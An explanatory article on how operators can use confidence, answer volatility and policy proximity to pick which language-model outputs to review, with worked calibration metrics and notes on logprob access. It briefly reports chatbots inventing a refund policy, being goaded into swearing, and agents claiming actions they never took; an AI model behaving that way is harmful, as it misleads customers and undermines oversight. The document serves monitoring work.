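# Confidence, volatility and policy proximity as risk signals in AI outputs

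## What counts as a risk signal and how one is tested

Organisations that deploy language models put out far more text than their staff can check, so they can use risk signals to choose what to check. A risk signal is a number they compute from a model's output or behaviour to estimate whether that output is wrong or breaks a policy. The most familiar one is confidence, or how sure the model appears to be. Volatility is how much the output changes when someone asks the same thing again. Policy proximity is how close an output or a request is to the line between what a written policy permits and forbids.

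Suppose a retailer's customer-service assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, and its quality team has time to read 200 of them, or 2%. Such a small share is common. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* puts manual quality review in contact centres at less than 5% of conversations, and Google's *Sampling rules* describes a product feature that selects a subset of conversations for managers to read. If one in ten of the assistant's replies is wrong and the team picks its 200 at random, it will find about 20 of the day's 1,000 errors. To find more without reading more, the team needs a way to pick replies that are more likely to be wrong.

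### The three signals

Two of the signals depend on how a model writes. It works in tokens, units of text that are often a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token that could come next a raw score $z_i$, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The drawing is known as sampling, and it is why one prompt can yield different replies. A setting named temperature, $T$, controls how widely the draw ranges:

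$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at $T=1$, those probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T=0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T=2$. When $T$ is near zero, sampling almost always selects the most likely token.

Confidence comes in two main forms. Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it produced. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole reply, but this product shrinks with every added token, so evaluators often take its $n$-th root for a reply of $n$ tokens. Stated confidence is what the model reports when asked how confident it is, in words or as a number such as 80%. Evaluators can ask for it even when they can't see token probabilities, and *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial providers often restrict access to those.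 A model's token probabilities can track its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026).

Measuring volatility takes more than one output. The operator might ask the assistant ten times whether a customer can return opened headphones, or ask once in each of ten wordings. If nine replies allow the return and one refuses it, agreement is 0.9. A model that has learned the answer should repeat it, while a model that is guessing should vary its answers. However, a model that has learned a wrong answer will also repeat it. Free-text replies can differ in every word and still mean the same thing. One way to handle this is semantic entropy, in which the evaluator groups the sampled answers by meaning and then computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups.

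Policy proximity is a working term with no settled definition. A policy boundary is wherever a given classifier, model or reviewer draws it, and researchers who measure something like nearness to it have placed it quite differently. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) uses the decision boundary of a safety classifier, on the grounds that the classifier errs most often there. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) places the boundary where a model is about as likely to refuse a request as to comply. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents safety classifiers for Polish, labels each training text with the percentage of annotators who put it in a harmful category, and counts a text at 40–60% as ambiguous. *PolicyMem* (2026) uses a geometric score of how strongly a response aligns with each of a set of stored policies. These methods need not agree about the same reply, and even one method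 can give inconsistent results. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), models acting as safety judges changed some verdicts when the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning.

Nearness to the boundary is also different from the probability of a breach. A reply full of threats is far past the boundary, and a decent classifier will give it a high probability of being unsafe. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for prompts in Bangla, uses two separate numbers for this reason. The filter refuses a prompt if its estimated probability of being unsafe reaches 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if an uncertainty score, one minus the highest class probability, reaches 0.45. A prompt with a 0.97 probability of being unsafe has an uncertainty of at most 0.03, so it is far from the boundary, but the filter still refuses it.

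### Wrong, forbidden and harmful

"Risk" here covers both false statements and inappropriate ones. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. No such policy existed, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. A profanity filter would have let the chatbot's false statement through. In January 2024, a frustrated customer got the parcel company DPD's chatbot to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear. Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* describes this case alongside a more recent Australian one. Fact-checking would not have caught the DPD reply, because swearing makes no false claim.

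Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, gave wrong prices and also talked about its "mother". Comments from the company suggest that the remarks about its mother came from scripts written years earlier. If so, the model never generated those remarks, and there were no token probabilities to inspect for them.

The two kinds of failure overlap, because policies often forbid particular false statements. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a vendor's trial of its own sales agent, describes training the agent not to offer discounts or terms outside the site's policy and, separately, not to make claims that are absent from the catalogue. An invented product feature is probably false as well as forbidden, while an unauthorised discount is an offer that nobody approved. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar,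 Singh and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores support conversations separately for claims of actions that the agent never took and for compliance with its guardrails, and a conversation must pass both checks.

Confidence and volatility relate to whether an answer is correct. They can miss a policy breach, because an assistant can give correct instructions for something its policy forbids, with high confidence and in nearly the same words on every run. Policy proximity can help detect such a breach, but it helps little in judging whether a factual answer, such as a shop's opening time, is correct.

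Neither kind of failure comes with a fixed cost. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US standards institute, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For a single output that gives

$$\text{output risk} = P(\text{wrong or breaks a policy}) \times \text{harm if it does}$$

If a reply has a 20% chance of misstating the opening hours, and the mistake would waste $2 of somebody's time, its output risk is 40 cents. If another has a 2% chance of inventing a refund right, and the mistake would cost $812, as in Moffatt, its output risk is about $16. A team that sorts by probability alone will still read the opening-hours reply first. The cost also depends on where the answer appears. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* contrasts a chatbot that looks up office hours on a public page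 with one that addresses customers by name inside a logged-in account, where they have more reason to rely on what they read.

None of the three signals measures severity directly. Moderation filters show how severity differs from probability. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the adjustable filters on its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might find the second more severe. Those filters block on probability alone. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for its cloud customers, also score severity. One sample response there scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.43 for its severity. An operator who wants an estimate of severity therefore needs a separate tool or a person's judgement.

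### Calibration and discrimination

To test a signal, an evaluator needs a set of outputs and, for each one, the signal's value and a label, $y_i$, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. (For policy breaches, 1 means that the output complied.) The evaluator can then measure calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks good outputs above bad ones, whatever its scale.

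Two invented models show the difference between calibration and discrimination, which people often confuse. Each handles the retailer's 10,000 replies and gets 9,000 right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every reply. Model B assigns 0.65 to each correct reply and 0.45 to each wrong one.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

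$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of outputs in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of outputs. Model A fills one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.90, so its ECE is 0. With ten equal-width bins, Model B fills two. Its correct replies are in one bin, with confidence 0.65 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.35. Its wrong replies are in the other, with confidence 0.45 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.45. Weighting each gap by the share of outputs in its bin gives an ECE of $0.9 \times 0.35 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.36$, which is very poor.

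Ten bins is only a convention, though, and ECE depends on the number of bins. With three equal-width bins, confidences of 0.45 and 0.65 both fall in the middle one, which has an accuracy of 0.90 and an average confidence of 0.63. Model B's ECE drops to 0.27 without any change in its behaviour, because its underconfidence on right replies and overconfidence on wrong ones partly cancel out. Narrow bins can raise ECE, because the accuracy of a bin with only a few outputs varies by chance and ECE counts that variation as miscalibration. With one output per bin, the perfectly calibrated Model A would score 0.18.

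*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports both ordinary ECE and a version with the same number of outputs in each bin. The second version avoids nearly empty bins, but evaluators must still choose how many bins to use. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed ECE without bins. ECE figures computed with different binnings are not comparable.

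For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of right answers that score at or above it against the share of wrong answers that do. Its area has a simpler reading, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. In symbols, with $s^+$ for the score of the right answer and $s^-$ for the wrong one,

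$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

Model B wins every such comparison and scores 1.0. Model A ties every one and scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, because ties get half credit. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* states this rule explicitly. Some papers omit the tie term from the formula, and applying that version literally would give Model A a score of 0.

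The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Model A has a Brier score of $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$, and Model B has one of $0.9 \times 0.35^2 + 0.1 \times 0.45^2 \approx 0.13$, where lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting certainty gives 0.30. ECE lacks this property. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which is what Model A does.

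A Brier score mixes several things, however. It splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes:

$$\text{BS} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a)$$

The calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy, $a$. Both models have $a = 0.9$, so both have an uncertainty term of 0.09. Model A's calibration error and resolution are both zero, so its score stays at 0.09. Model B's resolution subtracts 0.09 because its confidence perfectly separates correct from incorrect answers, and its calibration error adds 0.13 because its confidence levels don't match its accuracy.

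That last term is why the Brier score rewards accuracy. A third model that was right 99% of the time and always reported 0.99 would score about 0.01, against Model A's 0.09, even though its calibration and sorting were no better. The term peaks at 50% accuracy and falls on either side, so someone who guesses on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875, the baseline in *Confidence Bench*. ffrench-Constant and colleagues read a lower Brier score as better calibration, whereas *Calibrated?* (2026) uses it as the main metric but explicitly does not treat it as a pure measure of calibration. The second reading is safer, particularly when the models being compared differ in accuracy.

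### What the operator gets

Back to the 200 replies. An operator who sets a threshold $t$ accepts every reply whose score $s_i$ is at or above it and reviews the rest. Coverage is the share that goes out without review:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Reading 2% of replies means 98% coverage, and what matters then is the error rate among the accepted replies.

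| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right / when wrong | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
| ECE (ten equal-width bins) | 0 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Errors among the 200 replies reviewed | about 20 | 200 |
| Error rate among accepted replies at 98% coverage | about 10% | 8.2% |
| Error rate among accepted replies at 90% coverage | about 10% | 0% |

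With Model A, all the replies tie, so the team is back to picking at random, whereas with Model B, every reply the team opens is an error. Model B is far more useful to this operator, but it has a worse ECE and Brier score.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration using their own pair of models, also each right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose errors stand out from its correct answers. They credit the difference to calibration. That can't be quite right by their own definition, since Model A is perfectly calibrated and flags nothing. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) lists this as a key limitation of ECE. They also call AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the confidence values are meaningful. That is a fair complaint when someone has to act on the value itself, for instance by multiplying it by a cost to get output risk. Model B's 0.65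 would badly overstate the danger of a reply that is certainly right, but it does no harm when the values are only used to rank a queue.

Model B's fault is also easier to fix. Given enough labelled replies, an operator could replace 0.65 with 1 and 0.45 with 0, and the ECE and Brier score would both fall to zero. Model A produces only one value, so replacing it would not help.

Some signals are not probabilities. A distance to a policy boundary has no natural percentage, and agreement across ten samples moves in steps of a tenth. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) evaluates stated confidence and agreement by AUROC for roughly this reason. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement is coarse, but either may still rank answers well.

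However, AUROC can overstate how useful a signal is to a small review team, because it averages over the whole ranking and the team reads only the lowest-ranked replies. Suppose a signal ranks 200 correct but oddly phrased replies lowest, then all 1,000 errors, then the other 8,800 correct replies. Its AUROC is 0.98, but a team that reads only the lowest 200 replies finds no errors.

It therefore helps to check error rates at the coverage an operator intends to use, and to compare signals at the same coverage. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compares four signals that each keep 1,724 answers. The worst signal accepts 62 wrong answers and the best accepts 9. Other methods in the study keep between 1,469 and 1,857 answers at their own settings, so a raw count of errors would favour whichever method accepted the fewest answers.

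Operators will mostly have to produce calibration figures themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any, though they present this as an illustration, not a full survey. Testing in-house requires labels, which are unreliable for customer service. Laskar and colleagues had five language models judge the same support conversations. Average agreement between pairs of judges on whether a conversation passed was 0.524 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The strongest agent in their test, GPT-5.4, passed 33.8% of conversations under the harshest judge and 58.6% under the most lenient. The same signal, tested on the same replies, may therefore look good or mediocre depending on which judge supplied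 the labels.

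## Confidence read from token probabilities

Token-probability confidence takes little extra computation to collect because a model already computes the probabilities to generate text. However, the number is easy to misread, and OpenAI does not release the probabilities for its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

### From raw scores to a single number

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant whether opened headphones can be returned, and for the first token of the reply, "Yes" gets a raw score, or logit, of 3, "No" gets 1, "Only" gets 0 and every other token gets a far lower score. With $T=1$, the formula from the previous section, known as softmax, gives "Yes" a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^0) = 0.84$, "No" 0.11 and "Only" 0.04. Each later token's probability depends on all the tokens before it.

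For a reply $s$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the joint probability is the product of the token probabilities:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of three tokens, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, gives 0.36. Software usually adds their logarithms instead, because a product of hundreds of fractions becomes too small to store accurately, so providers return log probabilities, or "logprobs". For these three tokens, the logprobs are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, which add up to −1.02, and $e^{-1.02}$ is again 0.36.

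Because this product shrinks with length, it is unsuitable for comparing replies of different lengths, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token reply has a joint probability of 0.37 and a 500-token reply has one of 0.007. The usual remedy is the $n$-th root from the previous section, known as length normalisation:

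$$\tilde{P}(s \mid x) = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\Bigr)$$

The geometric mean probability of the three tokens is about 0.71. Perplexity is the reciprocal of this mean, about 1.41, so it ranks replies in the opposite order and adds no information. A perplexity of 1.41 loosely means that the model was choosing among 1.4 equally likely tokens at each step.

The same probabilities can be summarised in other ways. *Functional Entropy* (2026) includes the minimum token probability among its measures for predicting whether generated code works, because one low-probability token may be enough to spoil a reply. Other methods take a plain average. These summaries can differ widely, as they do when the three-token reply is compared with a 40-token reply in which 39 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, the number of days a customer has to return something, has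 a probability of 0.4.

| | Three-token reply | 40-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Perplexity (lower is more confident) | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| Mean token probability | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The 40-token reply is riskier by joint or minimum probability. It looks very safe by the other three measures, although the doubtful token is the one that could cost the retailer money.

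Token entropy also takes account of the tokens the model could have written but didn't. At each step it is

$$H_t = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If 50 rivals have 0.01 each, it is 3.8 bits. Another measure in *Functional Entropy*, the probability margin, is the gap between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the reply. The margin is 0 with one rival and 0.49 with 50, so the one-rival case is more uncertain by margin but less uncertain by entropy. Both measures require the probabilities of alternative tokens, which some interfaces don't return even when they return the probability of the chosen one.

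### Multiple choice and P(True)

Multiple-choice questions are easier to handle because the whole answer is a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, labelled the options with letters and read the probability of each letter. The largest models it tested, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of tests in this format.

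But those probabilities only compare the options offered. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell, calibration got worse, and even the largest model avoided the new option.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat probability that falls on tokens other than the answer letters. If A has 0.40, the other three letters share 0.20 and unrelated tokens have the rest, rescaling the letters to add up to 1 gives A 0.67. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) recommend this step in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. With their best prompt, chat-style models put 99% of their probability on the letters on average, while base models, which have only learned to predict text, put 24% there. Without rescaling, evaluators would mistake a base model's trouble with the format for doubt about the answer.

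Customers rarely supply a list of options, so Kadavath and colleagues devised a version for free-text answers. The model first writes an answer. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and that answer, and chooses whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability it assigns to "(A)" is the score, which they named P(True). This requires one extra call, and it estimates whether the answer is correct, whereas a joint probability measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording.

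P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration more than ranking. Including five sampled answers in the prompt, among them the one under review, helped considerably on short questions but less on code and multi-step maths. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. But these were mainly plain language models from 2022, and Müller and colleagues got much worse results from recent models.

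### Likely wording and true claims

A joint or length-normalised probability measures how likely a particular wording is. Plain language models are often well calibrated in the sense that, of the tokens they give an 80% probability, about 80% come next in text like their training data. But a common myth is also likely text, so it can get a high probability despite being false. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) argues that a score can correctly rank sequences by the probability the model assigns them and still be a poor measure of confidence.

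Token probabilities can understate a model's confidence in an answer because correct phrasings compete with each other. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both correct. Suppose the assistant has three ways to say that opened headphones can be returned, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and one way to say that they can't, with a probability of 0.25. The correct meaning has a total probability of 0.75, but no correct reply scores above 0.30, and one scores lower than the wrong reply. Semantic entropy is designed to avoid this problem.

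Length normalisation doesn't solve that problem, and it has its own drawbacks. The result is not a true probability distribution, as *MARS* (2024) notes, so the 0.71 above can't be read as a probability. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) cites evidence that normalised scores remain poorly calibrated with output quality. Normalising can also discard useful information. On three sets of maths problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that it lowered the AUROC of the ordinary log-probability score, and that length alone, with shorter answers counted as more confident, was a competitive signal. The models probably wrote longer answers to problems they were more likely to get wrong. That may not hold in customer service, where a reply might be long because the customer asked three questions. Operators should test reply length as a signal by itself before attributing a score's performance to token probabilities.

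Equal weighting can make the score too high or too low. In the 40-token reply, routine words almost hide the doubtful number of days, because raising that token's probability from 0.4 to 0.99 would lift the normalised score only from 0.97 to 0.99. According to *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025), one unusual word with a low probability can also drag down the score of a whole reply, even when later tokens have high probabilities. Using the minimum token probability would catch the number of days, but it would also flag a correct reply that opened with an odd greeting.

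Some methods therefore give more weight to the tokens that most affect the meaning. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes TokenSAR, which removes each token in turn, uses a separate language model to measure how much the meaning changes, and weights the token accordingly. Deleting "the" would change little, whereas deleting "30" from "30 days" should change more. The method depends on the second model detecting these changes, and Müller and colleagues left it out of their tests partly because they considered such models inadequate for scientific text.

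Other methods use only some of the tokens. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) examines one of these, UQAC, which multiplies the probabilities of the selected tokens, usually including those of the answer. The paper's objection is that this product also depends on how many tokens the method selects. Three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.86, and ten give 0.60, so a low score might reflect a longer selection rather than more doubt.

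### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability of the answer then depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the customer has 30 days", the token "30" is almost certain to follow in the reply, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The model's overall probability for an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ it might have written:

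$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

The operator sees only the probability of the final answer given one piece of reasoning. If the assistant answers the same question ten times, its reasoning might lead to 30 days in six runs and 14 days in four, with the final number having a probability of 0.99 in every run. Each run suggests near certainty, although the model's overall probability for 30 days is only about 0.6. Including the reasoning tokens in the score doesn't solve the problem, because the answer may be only a handful of tokens among thousands.

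This effect is stronger in some models than in others. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and put almost all the probability on a single letter. Alibaba's Qwen3 and two models that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 discussed several options as they reasoned. Their final probabilities were more spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't test it because the companies don't publish the details. The evidence on Magistral is also weaker. Its reasoning often failed to stop, so the researchers cut it off and added a request for a single letter, which may have affected the probabilities.

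### Token-level and meaning-level confidence on long answers

In the first of the study's two experiments, up to 20 model variants answered 25,316 multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers compared the letter's probability with accuracy. Base models were generally better calibrated than their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, which the researchers call polarisation, though most of Mistral's tuned models did not.

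They also report higher ECE on harder questions. For the polarised models, much of that increase may come from lower accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.49 if it is right half the time, though its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

The second experiment concerns long answers, which are closer to what most operators have to check. Twelve open-weight instruction-tuned or reasoning models answered science and maths questions from eight datasets (the abstract counts seven). Answers averaged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Each dataset supplied 250 questions. Each model wrote ten answers to each arithmetic question. For multiple-choice questions, it wrote ten arguments about whether each of the four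 options was correct. This produced 685,000 responses, and every method scored the same ones.

Besides stated confidence, which also did badly, the study compares three methods:

- P(True), as described above.
- Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, which looks at the likely alternatives to each token, checks whether they would contradict the text or preserve its meaning, and multiplies the resulting scores.
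- Answer consistency, which is the share of the ten responses that reach the same final answer, however they word it.

P(True) failed in much the same way as the letter probabilities. Many models scored nearly all their answers close to 1.0, with no meaningful relation to whether they were right. CCP gave nearly every long answer a score near zero. Multiplying the token scores can do that by itself, since 1,000 tokens at 0.995 each give 0.007. A single mistake in judging an alternative could also ruin a whole score, and grammatical words diluted the rest. CCP was designed for individual claims, but Müller and colleagues applied it to whole answers because extracting the claims was resource-intensive and unreliable.

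Answer consistency was the only method that tracked accuracy well across models and datasets. This fits the reasoning problem above, because repeated runs sample different pieces of reasoning, while a token probability reflects just one. The researchers offer a similar explanation but say their study can't establish it.

The study's design limits how far the result extends. On multiple-choice questions, each response is a yes-or-no judgement about one option, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. The main chart shows the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, with every non-empty bin counted equally, however few responses it holds. The correlation could also be perfect when calibration is poor, for example if accuracy rose in a straight line from 50% to 58% as confidence rose from 10% to 90%. The calibration plots are therefore better evidence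 than the correlations. The tasks have definite answers that software can compare, whereas two replies to a complaint may agree on the refund and differ on the deadline. The method also needs ten responses, while a token probability needs only one.

The study's verdict on token probabilities may not hold for operators who only want to sort a review queue, because it is based on calibration, with AUROC reported only for completeness. Polarised scores could still rank answers well, for instance if right answers scored 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.999. Müller and colleagues argue that differences this small are mostly noise, and that recalibration can't recover information the scores have lost. They may well be right, but an operator with a few hundred labelled replies can check this directly.

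### Access to token probabilities

Many operators can't run that check on the model they use. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove the settings that request log-probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so the check can't be run on those two. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms in its 3 September entry that Astra doesn't support log-probabilities. Operators using the other three models have to choose between reasoning and token probabilities, and turning reasoning off may make the replies worse.

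A setting in the documentation doesn't guarantee usable data. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that several GPT-5 models with reasoning off returned the probability of the chosen token, but that asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error. Without alternatives, an operator can't compute entropy or margins. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence score for classification labels reported getting an empty list whenever the request also required a fixed output format. These user reports concern older models, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since, but they are a good reason to test a request before building a review process on it.

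Other companies' interfaces also have gaps in their support for log-probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini through the interface that accepts OpenAI-style requests. A reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them, but did not discuss Google's own Gemini interface. Microsoft's API reference offers log-probabilities as a measure of confidence, but for speech transcription with models such as gpt-4o-transcribe. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4o-transcribe on its own platform in February 2027.

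Operators who run open-weight models on their own servers have the most freedom. Müller and colleagues did this, but their software still returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. For one base model, Google's Gemma 3, none of the answer letters were among those 20, so the researchers had to drop it from the multiple-choice experiment. Operators who depend on Astra could instead send its replies to a second model that exposes probabilities, such as GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, and ask it the P(True) question. The score would reflect the second model's confidence in the reply, and the operator would need to test it against labelled replies like any other signal.

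## Confidence the model states in words

An operator who can't get token probabilities, as with GPT-6 Astra, can still ask the model to state its confidence. Including a number in the same reply as the answer adds only a few tokens, whereas checking agreement across ten samples takes ten replies. However, the model generates the number in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process ties the number to the chance that the answer is right.

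### Ways of asking

Evaluators can ask a model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. In their benchmark, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, also tried five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". Evaluators must convert labels into numbers to compute calibration, and a short list of labels leaves many answers tied. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to state its confidence in several formats. On maths benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.74 when the model chose between "low", "medium" and "high", and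 0.82 when it gave a probability.

A prompt can request the model's confidence in one answer or in every option. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for a single probability on true-or-false questions and one per option on multiple-choice questions. They rescaled the multiple-choice probabilities when the total wasn't 1. For example, if a model gives four options 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 1.2, the first becomes 0.5. Asking about every option also shows which answer came second, but a customer's question rarely comes with options.

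A model writes from left to right, so a confidence score stated before the answer can reflect only the question and any reasoning so far. An operator could use that score to send hard questions to a stronger model before paying for a reply, but not to tell a good reply from a bad one to the same question. A score stated after the answer can also reflect the answer itself. Michael and colleagues put the answer first, as do ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

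Evaluators can also ask for the model's confidence in a separate call, as in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), whose title states its finding. The rating may also depend on whether the prompt presents the answer as the model's own or the user's, a comparison made in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). An operator could try both versions on a few hundred labelled replies. Evaluators can use similar prompts to have agents rate tasks they have finished, or to have models predict whether they will refuse a request.

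### Stated confidence against accuracy

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan they had preregistered. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Recalculating from each model's results, weighted by the number of questions in each set, gives lower averages of about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

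That average conceals large differences between the sets. The figures below give each model equal weight.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
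| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models got at least 95% right. The other seven models got between 29% and 45% right, but their average stated confidence was between 64% and 90%. An operator who saw only the stated confidence could easily have mistaken one of these seven for one of the four accurate models. Llama 3.1 8B got 34% right and stated 89% confidence on average, while o3 got 97% right and stated 82%.

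In HaluEval, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and told each model that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average. o3 averaged 54%, with an expected calibration error of only 0.02, so overconfidence was common but not universal.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for newer models. The researchers kept only the questions for which every model returned a usable response, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. If the puzzles dropped for formatting trouble were the hardest, the remaining 86 may understate the problem.

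### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

SciQ and the logic puzzles differ in subject, format and difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy when the prompt describes a man who has reached 80, but guessing within one year is hard for almost any person described.

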